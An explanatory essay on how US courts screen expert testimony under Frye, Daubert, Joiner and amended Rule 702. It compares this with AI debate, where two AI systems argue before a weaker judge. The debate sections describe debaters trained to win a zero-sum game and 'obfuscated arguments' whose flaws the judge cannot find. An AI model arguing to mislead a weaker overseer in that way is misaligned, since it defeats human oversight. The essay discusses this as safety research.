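# The Daubert standard: excluding expert testimony that cannot be checked, and whether a judge of AI debaters could do the same

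## Expert witnesses, burdens of proof and AI debate: the basic ideas

The Daubert standard is the American federal courts' answer to the general problem of claims that a judge cannot evaluate and the other side cannot refute. In court, these claims come from expert witnesses, such as a toxicologist who testifies that a drug caused a birth defect. The standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, requires the trial judge to find such testimony reliable before a jury may hear it. Among other things, the judge asks whether the expert's theory can be tested and whether it has been. Under an older test, from the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*, the judge asked only whether the expert's field accepted the method.

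AI safety researchers face the same question. One proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is to have two of them argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Like a court, that judge may hear arguments that it cannot follow and that the opposing system cannot refute. Courts have dealt with this problem for a century, and scholars have studied how well they do it, so the courts' record is relevant to whether the judge of an AI debate could screen arguments in a similar way.

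### Who decides what at a trial

In an American jury trial, the lawyers present the evidence, the judge rules on which evidence the jury may hear, and the jury settles the disputed facts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges, describes this division of labor and warns that courts "may not be competent" to reach a reasoned decision when experts contradict each other on unfamiliar matters and the participants cannot fully understand the dispute.

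Most witnesses are lay witnesses, who tell the jury what they saw or heard. Expert witnesses may also give opinions, and may base them on facts they did not observe. The committee notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the federal rule on expert testimony, use a Tennessee case to illustrate the same distinction in a neighboring rule. A lay witness may say that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may say that bruising around the eyes is a sign of skull trauma. Jurors can compare the first statement with their own experience, but they have to take much of the second on trust.

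The party that offers a piece of evidence is its proponent. If the other side objects to an expert, the proponent must show the judge that the witness has expertise that will help the jury, that the opinion rests on enough facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. The judge must find each of these more likely than not, a standard of proof called the preponderance of the evidence. Lawyers call the judge's screening "gatekeeping".

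A burden of proof also settles ties. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) concerned a Labor Department rule for disability claims, including those of coal miners with black lung disease. Under the rule, the claimant won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court rejected it because the party that bears the burden of persuasion must lose a tie. The case did not involve screening experts, but the same reasoning applies. A judge who has heard both sides and still cannot say whether a method is reliable can rule that the proponent has not shown it to be.

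The judge may not decline to rule. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the current edition of the judges' handbook, discusses *McClain v. Metabolife*, in which a trial judge tried to do so. After a full hearing on two witnesses who were to testify about pharmacology and chemistry, the judge did not "pretend to know enough" to exclude them and let the jury hear both. The appeals court held that the judge had abdicated the gatekeeping role, which was in itself an abuse of discretion.

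The judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence at all, which is a question of admissibility, and the jury decides how much the evidence counts, which is a question of weight. If the judge finds that an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion, the expert's failure to read every study on the subject is a matter of weight, according to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, and the opponent can bring it up in front of the jury. The two questions can be hard to tell apart. In *Elcock v. Kmart*, which the National Academies also discuss, a trial judge counted an expert's criminal fraud against him, though the fraud had no connection with his professional work. The appeals court called that an error. If the dispute had been over whether the expert had really looked at the data he claimed to have used, the judge would have had to decide whom to believe, because the answer bears on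 the method itself.

The proponent has to show that the expert's testimony is reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that it is correct. A judge can therefore admit two experts who contradict each other and leave the jury to choose between them.

### How the exclusion of one expert can end a case

Summary judgment is a ruling that ends a case before trial because one side lacks evidence on a point it must prove. The leading decision is *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986). A widow had sued a number of companies over her husband's death, which she blamed on asbestos, and one of them, Celotex, replied that she had no admissible evidence that he ever came into contact with its products. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Celotex did not have to prove the opposite. It was enough to point out that evidence was missing on something she would have to prove at trial, because a complete failure of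 proof on one essential element "renders all other facts immaterial." (Whether her documents did fill the gap was a matter the Court left to the appeals court.)

In a suit over a drug or a chemical, the plaintiff must prove causation and can seldom do so without an expert. Defendants therefore often file two motions together, one to exclude the plaintiff's expert and one for summary judgment. If the first succeeds, the second usually does too. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad*, a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, said that he had breathed in fibers from his father's work clothes as a child. Two experts supported him, but according to the National Academies, neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work or how much, if any, reached the son. The appeals court upheld summary judgment for the railroad, which did not have to prove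 that the clothes were free of asbestos.

In *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, the chapter's previous version, Berger (2011) observes that Daubert has had its greatest impact before trial, even though rules of evidence exist to govern trials. Plaintiffs who lose their expert on a crucial issue cannot win, and their case usually never reaches a jury. They also do not get to try again with a better expert. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the trial judge admitted the plaintiffs' experts and the jury found for the plaintiffs. The appeals court then decided that the judge should have excluded the experts, and entered judgment for the defendants. The Supreme Court refused the plaintiffs a new trial. Berger notes that plaintiffs must therefore guess how much to spend on additional experts they may not need.

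Rule 702 applies the same test to both sides, but losing an expert can hurt a plaintiff more. A plaintiff who loses the only expert on causation has no case to put before a jury, while a defendant who loses an expert can still win if the plaintiff's proof falls short.

### AI debate

AI debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions on which people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one unaided. Both systems see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which system said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and each system learns in training to maximize its chance of winning, so it gains by finding fault with the other. Irving, Christiano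 and Amodei compare this with Go, where a novice who could not judge a single expert move can still watch two experts play to the end and count the score. They hoped that opponents would expose false steps, and hypothesized that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they left to be settled by experiment.

### Three meanings of "cannot be checked"

A judge in either setting may say that a claim cannot be checked and mean quite different things by it.

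The claim may be untestable in principle, so that no observation would come out differently if it were false. Imagine an expert who testifies that a chemical made a patient ill through a process that leaves no trace in the body and does not change how often exposed people fall ill. No amount of time or money would let the other side test this claim. The committee notes in the U.S. Code address this sort of testimony when they contrast a theory that someone can challenge "in some objective sense" with one that is merely subjective and conclusory. Irving and colleagues mention a similar case, a debate over a coin toss in which nobody ever reveals the coin. The coin landed on one side, but nothing either debater can say would help a judge work out which.

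A claim may also be testable but untested. In *United States v. Gabaldon*, a murder case, an accident reconstructionist was ready to testify that the inside of a car left the defendant too little room to hit the victim with much force. He conceded that one could test this by putting the defendant in the car and taking measurements. No one had done so, and the appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear him. In a case like this, the missing test counts against the proponent, who could easily have run it and chose not to.

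In the remaining situation, a test exists, but this judge can't get it done with the time and money available. The plaintiff in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* had a rare leukemia and blamed the benzene he had worked with. The disease is so uncommon that a study large enough to give a statistically significant result would be very hard to carry out. The trial judge excluded the plaintiff's expert on causation. The appeals court reversed and accepted the expert's opinion, which was based on several bodies of evidence, none of them sufficient alone. The National Academies explain that courts make a similar allowance for engineers, who can testify that a safer car was possible without having built one. In such cases, the absence of a test is weak evidence against a claim, since a true claim would be untested too.

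AI debate was meant to help with claims of this last sort, because what a judge can check depends partly on the procedure. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. The judge could never do this count, but one debater can be made to state both the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater must then split that half in the same way, and so on, until the two disagree about a single number and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a limit of 2<sup>60</sup>, which is more than a billion billion, this takes sixty halvings.

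The example works because the opponent can always say which half contains the error. For a judge's purposes, an argument is checkable if the available effort would probably uncover a flaw if there were one. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate. It is not checkable in this sense, even when every step is of a kind that can be tested.

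### The two errors of a screen

Any screen for claims can admit a false claim or exclude a true one. Unless a judge gets better at telling true claims from false ones, the judge can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A judge who excluded every expert, for example, would keep out every false claim but also every true one. The number of experts excluded therefore does not show by itself how well a screen works.

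The share of claims that are false also matters. Suppose a judge excludes 80 percent of false claims and 20 percent of true ones. If 50 out of 100 claims are false, the judge excludes 40 false claims and 10 true ones, which seems useful. If only 10 are false, the same judge excludes 8 false claims and 18 true ones.

These numbers are hard to get in court, because a ruling seldom shows which error, if any, the judge has made. In *Truck Insurance Exchange v. MagneTek*, the plaintiff's experts relied on a theory that wood can, under certain conditions, catch fire at temperatures far below its normal ignition temperature. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of their testimony because neither they nor other scientists had tested the theory enough to show that it was reliable. The court was judging the evidence for the theory, which could still be true.

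The two errors also differ in what can be done about them afterward. If a judge wrongly excludes the only expert on an essential point, the plaintiff's case is usually over unless an appeals court reverses the decision. If a judge wrongly admits an expert, the opponent can still cross-examine the expert and call others to contradict the testimony, which seems a good reason to lean toward admission. But the less the jury understands, the weaker that reason is. One federal judge, quoted by the National Academies, wrote that jurors weighing an expert's testimony are "necessarily handicapped" by their own lack of expertise. Cross-examination also helps only if the opponent can find what is wrong with the testimony, since otherwise the jury hears a confident expert and no effective reply.

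## What Frye and Daubert ask of a scientific claim

### Frye and the blood-pressure test

In November 1920 a gunman killed a Washington physician, Dr. R. W. Brown. The following August James Alphonso Frye, already in custody for other crimes, confessed to the murder. He later retracted the confession, saying he had made it up to share the reward money with a detective. His alibi failed, and his lawyers turned to William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who thought he could detect lies from a person's blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), a history of the case in a journal of psychiatry and law, describes how Marston tested Frye in jail and concluded he was innocent. The trial judge would not let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

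The appeals court upheld the conviction in a two-page opinion. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. United States*, explained the theory behind Marston's test, which was that emotion acts on the nerves that control blood pressure, so the effort of lying raises it, while telling the truth takes no effort. He did not ask how often the test gave the right answer. He wrote that courts would go a long way in admitting testimony deduced from a well-recognized principle, but that the principle must first have gained "general acceptance" in its field. Physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted Marston's test, so the jury should not hear about it.

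Under this rule, the judge doesn't have to evaluate the science, only find out what people in the field think, which is much easier to learn from witnesses and textbooks. In Frye's case, the field had good reason to withhold acceptance. Around the time of the trial, John Larson, who pioneered police use of lie tests, wrote to Marston offering him records of people who had lied without any appreciable change in blood pressure.

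Much depends on whom the judge counts as the field. Van Orsdel looked to physiologists and psychologists, who did not make their living from lie tests. If he had looked to the people who gave the tests, he would probably have found general acceptance. The rule can also exclude a sound method, because a new method is inadmissible until the field accepts it.

Marston did not want jurors to check his work. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore suggested amplifying the blood-pressure reading so that the jury could watch it move as the witness spoke. Marston refused because he believed only trained experts should interpret the record, which would have left a jury with little to rely on besides his word.

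### The Bendectin cases

Lawyers understood Frye to cover only novel techniques, according to Gross (1996) in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*. But the case that ended its use in federal courts was about a common drug and involved nothing novel. The drug was Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. A 1995 appeals court opinion, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), gives an estimate that 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took it between 1957 and 1982. Roughly one child in a thousand is born with a limb defect whether or not the mother took the drug. If Bendectin was harmless, about 17,000 of these women would still have had a child with a limb defect, and many would have suspected the pill.

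The first Bendectin lawsuit came in 1977, and about 1,700 more followed between 1980 and 1991. In 1985 a federal judge in Ohio combined 818 of them and had a jury decide whether the drug causes any birth defects in humans. The jury found that it does not. In the roughly two dozen trials that followed, the manufacturer, Merrell, won fourteen verdicts and the plaintiffs won seven, but courts had reversed five of the seven by the time Gross wrote. He takes the inconsistent verdicts as proof that juries got the answer wrong at least several times.

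Scientists look for an effect like this by comparing the drug's chemical structure with those of known toxins, exposing cells to it in the laboratory, and giving it to animals. They also carry out epidemiological studies, which compare how often a condition occurs in people who took the drug and people who did not. Only epidemiological studies give direct evidence about people. They are slow and expensive, and no one has done them for many chemicals, but 38 had been published on Bendectin by 1989. Researchers in six of them reported some relationship with birth defects but judged it too weak to show causation. Researchers in the other 32 found no effect or drew no conclusion.

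The plaintiffs in *Daubert* were two children with limb defects. When Merrell asked for summary judgment based on this literature, the children answered with affidavits from eight experts. Some relied on animal studies, cell studies and chemical structure. Others had reanalyzed the data from published studies and said there was a statistical link, but they had not published their reanalyses.

The trial judge ruled that the animal, cell and chemical evidence could not support an opinion on causation without statistically significant epidemiology, and that the reanalysis was too vague and had never been peer reviewed. In 1991 the appeals court agreed, this time relying on Frye. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that scientists accept a reanalysis only after others in the field have scrutinized it. Gross calls that opinion poorly reasoned, although he thinks the company deserved to win. Scientists routinely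 reanalyze published data, and Frye was a rule about new methods. In his view, the problem with the plaintiffs' experts was that they were wrong, and the courts bent procedural rules to avoid ruling openly on a scientific question.

### Rule 702 replaces general acceptance

The Supreme Court reversed in 1993. All nine justices agreed that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, superseded Frye. At the time, Rule 702 allowed a qualified expert to testify if "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" would help the jury, and it did not mention general acceptance.

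Seven justices also joined the part of Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion on what should replace Frye. He derived the new requirement from two words in the rule. "Scientific" implies a grounding in the methods of science, and "knowledge" means more than subjective belief or speculation. The judge must therefore decide whether the reasoning behind the testimony is scientifically valid. The judge must also decide whether the testimony "fits", meaning it has a valid connection to the question in dispute. Chesbro (1994), in *Taking Daubert's*, gives the example of a stethoscope, which is good for taking a patient's pulse but cannot, on its own, show what caused the patient's cancer.

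Blackmun told judges to evaluate an expert's principles and methodology, not the conclusions. Chesbro, who represented the Daubert plaintiffs, considers this the core of the decision. He writes that experts on both sides had agreed that the right method was to weigh all four kinds of evidence together. His clients' experts said they had done this, so in his view their unpopular conclusion was a matter for the jury. Merrell had compared the safety of Bendectin to the law of gravity and argued that anyone who denied it must have reasoned badly. This argument has some merit, since a conclusion that contradicts 38 studies is a sign that the expert may have made a mistake. The Court loosened the distinction between methodology and conclusions four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*.

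Blackmun expected some weak evidence to get past judges. He wrote that the traditional ways to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence are vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury on the burden of proof. If the admitted evidence falls short of what a reasonable jury would need, the judge can end the case by summary judgment.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that Frye was gone and that judges had some duty to screen experts. He objected to the general advice on how to do it. He wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by the idea that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability, and he suspected that some federal judges would be too. He did not think the rule required them to become amateur scientists. (Researchers later surveyed judges on this very point.)

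### What the considerations can detect

Blackmun listed several factors a judge might consider and said they were not a checklist. The first is whether the expert's theory or technique can be tested and has been. This helps with claims so vague that nothing could count against them. Huber and Foster (1997), in *Science in the Courts*, give the example of multiple chemical sensitivities, a diagnosis with criteria so broad that no one could show that a given person doesn't have it. They also mention witnesses who avoid saying that an accident caused an illness by saying that it "activated" the illness. A defendant can't refute such a claim, and a jury has no way to weigh it.

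A false claim can still be testable, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese. *How Science Works* (Goodstein, 2000), a chapter that a physicist wrote for the judges' reference manual, adds that people pretending to do science will also make falsifiable predictions once they learn that real science makes them.

Testability is most useful as a consideration when the judge also looks at the test results. In *United States v. Bonds*, decided shortly after Daubert, the defendants challenged DNA matches made by the FBI's laboratory and offered evidence that its results were unreliable. The court admitted the matches, reasoning that anyone who offers evidence of a method's faults has conceded that the method can be tested. Haack (2010), in *Federal Philosophy of Science*, calls this a particularly egregious ruling. That criticism seems right, because the court's reasoning treats evidence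 that a method fails as a reason to let the jury hear the method's results.

Even a failed test may not show that a theory is false. Scientists nearly always have to add assumptions to a theory to get a prediction from it, and when the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong instead. Astronomers in the nineteenth century found that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. An expert witness can defend a bad theory in the same way, and a judge may not be able to tell that the theory is at fault.

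In peer review, other specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it, which gives trained people with no stake in the lawsuit a chance to find mistakes. It might have helped with Bendectin, since Kozinski later noted that the plaintiffs' experts in other cases had made glaring arithmetical errors. According to Goodstein, reviewers are superb at separating valid science from nonsense but less good at choosing between competing valid ideas, partly because they often compete with the author for money and space in journals. They are very poor at catching fraud because they assume other scientists report their data honestly. Blackmun acknowledged that sound work can also go unpublished because it is too recent or interests too few people.

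Blackmun also told judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate, and whether standards control how people use it. Of the factors, the error rate is the most direct evidence because it measures how often the method is wrong. Larson's records of calm liars were a first step toward an error rate for the blood-pressure test. But a jury can't tell from an error rate alone how likely the result in front of it is to be right. Suppose a lie test gives the wrong answer for 10 percent of liars and 10 percent of truthful people, and that 10 out of 100 witnesses lie. The test will flag 9 of the liars, but also 9 of the 90 truthful witnesses, so half of the people it flags will be honest. Huber and Foster make the same point about medical tests and child abuse, where no one can assess a positive finding without knowing how common the condition is.

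Scientists and lawyers also use the word "error" differently. Goodstein explains that to a scientist, an error is the uncertainty in any measurement, which a paper must report, while a mistake is something to fix and not mention. A laboratory's published error figure may therefore leave out mistakes such as switched samples. Written standards have a similar gap, because they can ensure that every examiner performs a technique the same way but not that the technique produces useful results.

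General acceptance remains one consideration among several under Daubert. A judge can use it to spot an expert who is alone in the field, and Huber and Foster suggest that a witness who disagrees with, say, a report of the National Academy of Sciences should bear a heavy burden of explaining why everyone else is wrong. But as under Frye, a field of practitioners may accept its own bad method. The two tests can lead to the same result, and courts have excluded lie detection by brain scan under both.

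Half the list was of little use for judging the testimony in Daubert itself. Kozinski observed that only one of the plaintiffs' experts had done original research. The others had read other people's studies and drawn different conclusions. He thought it made little sense to ask for the error rate of reading the literature and disagreeing with it. He also wondered how a judge should decide what error rate is acceptable, and what to make of a method that only the party's own experts had tested.

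### Testable, scientific and reliable

Blackmun cited the philosopher Karl Popper when he wrote that testing sets science apart. Popper wanted to know what distinguishes a theory like Einstein's, which made predictions that an eclipse could have disproved, from one like Freud's, which seemed able to explain anything that happened. He started from the fact that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can disprove it. Popper called a statement falsifiable, and therefore scientific, if it contradicts some possible report of an observable event at a particular place and time. In his view, scientists make bold guesses, deduce their consequences, and try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong.

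A theory that survives such attempts is "corroborated", in Popper's term. Haack, a philosopher who teaches law, stresses that Popper meant this only as a report on past tests. Corroboration does not show that the theory is true or even probable, and Popper wrote that it gives no information about the theory's reliability. He rejected induction altogether, so by his own account a theory's passing a test today is no reason to expect it to pass tomorrow. Haack finds it "downright bizarre" that a court looking for reliable testimony turned to Popper.

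In the same passage Blackmun cited a second philosopher, Carl Hempel, who also held that scientific statements must be capable of empirical test. But Hempel thought evidence could confirm a theory as well as refute it, while Popper thought it could only refute. The two men meant different things by "testable", and Haack suspects that Blackmun did not notice. She traces the confusion to the briefs and articles he had before him. The American Medical Association, for example, cited Popper in its brief and then said that some theories are so thoroughly tested that they become virtually incontrovertible, which directly contradicts Popper's view.

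Haack's more important charge, which does not depend on Popper, is that the Court confused being scientific with being reliable. *Trial and error* (Haack, 2005) argues that scientific evidence can be unreliable and that other kinds of evidence can be reliable. An honest laboratory can run a proper experiment and get the wrong answer, while an experienced mechanic can know why an engine failed without doing anything Popper would call science. If Haack is right, a judge who has established that a witness is a real scientist using a real scientific method has not yet established that the testimony is reliable, which is what the rule requires.

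One answer is that the citations don't matter much. Judges cite authorities to show that they are not making things up, and a judge can ask whether an expert has tested a theory without accepting Popper's rejection of induction. Goodstein takes roughly this view, though he has his own criticisms of Popper. He points out that scientists rarely try to refute their own theories, because nobody would spend years on a theory mainly to refute it. They leave that to their rivals, who do it willingly. But he thinks falsifiability is "not the worst" way to judge science after the fact, which is all a court has to do. Huber and Foster likewise defend it as a practical requirement on how a witness frames a claim.

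I think this defense justifies excluding a claim that cannot be tested, but not admitting a claim merely because it can be. If no observation could show that a claim is false, the opponent has nothing to investigate, and the judge has a reason to exclude it that does not depend on any theory of science. If some observation could show that it is false, the judge has learned only that a test is possible. The claim becomes more credible after passing a test it could easily have failed. Popper would not have accepted this inference, but Haack concedes that the courts' misreading of him is closer to the truth than his actual philosophy.

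### Research done for a lawsuit

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, where Kozinski again wrote the opinion in 1995. He wrote, with open discomfort, that judges with little training in science now had to settle disputes among well-qualified scientists about what good science is, and that he and his colleagues would "take a deep breath and proceed".

He chose a test that a judge could apply from outside the field: whether the experts had done their research independently of the litigation. He reasoned that a scientist who reached a finding before being hired had no fee to bias him toward it, and that the scientist's earlier record would limit how far he could tailor his testimony. Independent researchers must also satisfy whoever funds their work. And since few people are usually working on any given question, a lawyer has few such experts to choose from. None of the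 plaintiffs' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limb defects before being hired to testify in these cases.

An expert without independent research could still point to peer review. Without peer review, the expert had to explain exactly how he had reached his conclusion and cite an objective source, such as a treatise or a journal article, showing that at least a recognized minority of scientists used his method. The plaintiffs had offered only their experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances. Kozinski remarked that after more than a decade of lawsuits, no scientist outside the litigation had thought the work worth checking or even commenting on.

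A judge who cannot follow a piece of research can still easily verify its origin, which makes origin an attractive test. But origin is evidence about motive, and an expert with a bad motive may be right. Kozinski also made a large exception for fingerprint analysis and similar techniques, saying that origin should carry little weight for them because they exist mainly to serve the police and the courts. This exempts experts who regularly testify for the prosecution and whose methods have few users outside the legal system.

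Only one of the plaintiffs' experts, Dr. Palmer, was willing to say that Bendectin had caused these two children's defects. Kozinski excluded his testimony because Palmer had no tested or testable theory of how he had ruled out every other cause. The other experts might have been able to show that their methods were sound if the court had given them another chance. It did not, because they were prepared to say only that Bendectin could cause such defects, and the plaintiffs had to prove that it probably had caused these.

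### The doubled-risk rule

Under California law, the plaintiffs had to show that Bendectin more likely than not caused their injuries. Kozinski wrote that, in statistical terms, this meant showing that it more than doubled the risk.

The reasoning uses relative risk (RR), which is the rate of a condition among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Take 100,000 births to mothers who did not use the drug. At one in a thousand, 100 of the children have limb defects. Now suppose that among 100,000 births to mothers who did use it, 150 children have them. The relative risk is 1.5. About 100 of those 150 cases would have happened anyway, so 50 are due to the drug, which is 33 percent. If there are 200 cases, the relative risk is 2 and the drug accounts for 100 of them, or 50 percent. In general, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is

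(RR − 1) / RR.

At a relative risk of exactly 2 the odds are even, so the plaintiffs, who had the burden of proof, needed a figure above 2. None of their epidemiologists claimed one. Kozinski went further and said that a relative risk below 2 tends to disprove causation in the legal sense, even if it suggests that the drug causes some birth defects. The court upheld summary judgment for Merrell. Other courts have used the same threshold, including several in the litigation over silicone breast implants. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the defense lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, lists examples.

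The arithmetic is simple, but applying a group's relative risk to one person takes several assumptions. The relative risk has to reflect a real effect of the drug, not chance or some other difference between the women who took it and those who did not. One expert, Dr. Done, had presented a relative risk above 2 in an earlier Bendectin case, but according to Kozinski his methods were demonstrably faulty.

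The plaintiff also has to be typical of the people in the study, a point Kozinski discussed in a footnote about smoking and drinking. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all mothers drink, whether or not they smoke. Smoking raises the rate of a defect from 1 to 2.5 per thousand among those who don't drink, and from 5 to 6.5 among those who do. The overall rate rises from 3 to 4.5, a relative risk of 1.5, and a plaintiff who relied on that figure would lose. But among mothers who smoke but don't drink, the relative risk is 2.5, and smoking accounts for 60 percent of the cases. Kozinski accepted that a plaintiff could win with such a comparison, but the Bendectin experts had not tried to show that these two children differed from the average.

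Finally, the formula counts only the surplus of cases, which can be smaller than the number of people the exposure harmed. Imagine a chemical that gives 100 people cancer at 60 who would otherwise have got it at 70. Over their lifetimes there are no extra cases and the relative risk is 1, yet each person lost ten healthy years. The epidemiology chapter in the judges' reference manual raises this objection. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after first exposure, which in this example would show a large excess of cancers at 60. This does not fully answer the objection, because an exposure can move some cases into a period and others out of it, so the surplus in that period still understates the number of people affected. The problem hardly arises for limb defects,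 which are present at birth.

Some unfairness remains even when all the assumptions hold. With a relative risk of 1.5, the drug injured 50 of the 150 affected children, but none of them can recover damages. With a relative risk of 3, all 300 affected children can recover, including the 100 who would have had the defect anyway. Kozinski acknowledged that his rule would produce unjust results, but thought any rule would when the evidence consists of probabilities. The Federal Judicial Center explains that epidemiologists can say whether a drug can cause a disease, but do not study whether it did so in a particular person. The threshold of 2 comes from the legal burden of proof, and Kozinski let the states decide whether to change it.

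## The gap between data and conclusion: Joiner and the amended Rule 702

### An electrician's lung cancer

In *Daubert*, Blackmun told judges to evaluate an expert's method and leave the conclusion to the jury. This is hard when an expert relies on ordinary studies but draws a conclusion they do not support. General Electric and two other companies said this had happened in *General Electric v. Joiner*.

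Robert Joiner was an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, and often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, hazardous chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. Joiner learned in 1991 that he had small-cell lung cancer. He had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and his family had a history of lung cancer. He therefore claimed only that PCBs had "promoted" his cancer, meaning that without them it would have developed many years later, if at all.

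The Court's opinion, which FindLaw reprints, reviews the studies behind this claim. In some of them, infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected massive doses of concentrated PCBs into their abdomens or stomachs. Joiner was an adult who had got fluid with a much lower concentration of PCBs on his skin and sometimes in his eyes and mouth. The mice also had a different kind of tumor from his. No study had shown that PCBs cause cancer in adult mice, and one of Joiner's experts admitted that none had shown it in any other species. Joiner's side did not explain how the mouse studies supported the experts' conclusion about him. It argued as if the question were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

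The four studies of people were not much better. Researchers found more lung cancer deaths than expected among former workers at an Italian factory, but saw no grounds for linking the deaths to exposure at the plant. At a Monsanto plant that made PCBs, the increase was not statistically significant. Norwegian cable workers did have a significant increase, but they had worked with a particular mineral oil, and the study did not mention PCBs. A group in Japan exposed to PCBs also had a significant increase, but they had swallowed toxic rice oil and been exposed to many other possible carcinogens.

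The trial judge excluded the experts and granted summary judgment. The appeals court reversed, saying that because the rules favor admission, it would review exclusions by a "particularly stringent" standard. Huber and Foster, writing before the Supreme Court ruled, objected that this standard did not apply when a judge let an expert testify. In *GE v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court required the same deferential review, for "abuse of discretion", whether the judge admitted or excluded the testimony. It also upheld the exclusion of Joiner's experts. It said that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's "ipse dixit", his own say-so, and may decide that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

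### What was left of the line between method and conclusion

Joiner had relied on Blackmun's instruction to look only at methodology. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered that conclusions and methodology "are not entirely distinct from one another". This is hard to dispute when an expert's method is to read the literature and weigh it, because almost any conclusion can be called a product of that method. A judge can find out whether the expert used it properly only by comparing the conclusion with the literature. A lawyer for the *Daubert* plaintiffs had argued that the jury should judge an unpopular conclusion if the experts reached it by an accepted method. After *Joiner*, a judge can reply that the evidence does not come close to supporting the conclusion.

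The drawback is that a judge who examines the step from data to conclusion comes close to deciding whether the expert is right. The judge may also reject the studies one at a time without asking what they show together. The Court approved a finding that Joiner's studies were insufficient "individually or in combination", but its own opinion discussed them one at a time. Justice Stevens declined to join that part of the opinion. He pointed out that the experts had relied on the work of at least thirteen researchers, that the trial judge had discussed only six of the studies, and that the record before the Court contained only one of them.

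An appeals court that reviews for abuse of discretion will uphold a ruling it would not have made itself, unless the ruling was clearly wrong. That deference makes sense for questions such as whether a witness really examined the data, because the trial judge was there to hear the answer. It makes less sense for whether PCBs can promote lung cancer, because the answer is the same in every courthouse. Yet two judges could hear the same experts discuss the same studies and rule in opposite ways, and an appeals court could properly uphold both.

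The federal courts can avoid this by sending similar lawsuits to one judge for pretrial rulings, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. All the plaintiffs then get the same answer, but a single mistake can end hundreds of cases. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the majority in *Joiner*, recommended ways to make mistakes less likely, including specially trained law clerks and hearings where the judge can question the experts.

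### The amendments of 2000 and 2023

Before 2000, Rule 702 required only that an expert be qualified and have specialized knowledge that would help the jury, which is now part (a). An amendment that year added three requirements. In their present form, the testimony must (b) rest on sufficient facts or data and (c) be the product of reliable principles and methods, and (d) the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An expert like Joiner's might satisfy (c), since toxicologists use animal studies, and still fail (b) or (d).

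According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2024), which favors strict screening, the 2000 amendment was meant to impose a more rigorous approach than some courts were using, but many courts disregarded it. They held that if an expert had too little data or applied a method badly, the jury should consider that when deciding how much weight to give the testimony. JD Supra's *New Amendment Reiterates and Reinforces the Existing Standard for Admissibility* cites *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* as an example. In that case, an appeals court refused to exclude an expert even though the opposing party objected to the parameters of his computer simulation.

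The committee that drafts the evidence rules spent six years on a response, an amendment to Rule 702 that took effect in December 2023. Capra (2024), the committee's reporter, describes his part in the work in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. A critical report on forensic science had persuaded him that courts needed better safeguards against unreliable forensic experts. Someone asked him whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to attach a long note about forensic evidence. Capra replied that notes may only explain changes to the text.

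Under the new text, the proponent must demonstrate to the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets all four requirements. The draft had used "preponderance of the evidence", which means the same thing but was very unpopular. The committee received more than 500 comments, many of them objections from plaintiffs' lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘More Likely Than Not,’ New Rule 702 Nearing Approval*. The amendment also changed part (d), which had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. The judge must now look at the opinion itself, so an examiner who compares two samples properly but overstates what the comparison shows can fail this requirement.

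The burden was already law before the 2023 amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a proponent must prove the facts on which admissibility depends by a preponderance of the evidence. But Rule 104(a), which governs such decisions, does not mention the burden. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that this omission caused some of the trouble with Rule 702. After the 2023 amendment, some people argued that every future amendment would have to spell out the burden. In May 2026 the committee therefore recommended publishing for comment a new sentence in Rule 104(a) that would place the burden on the proponent unless another rule provides otherwise.

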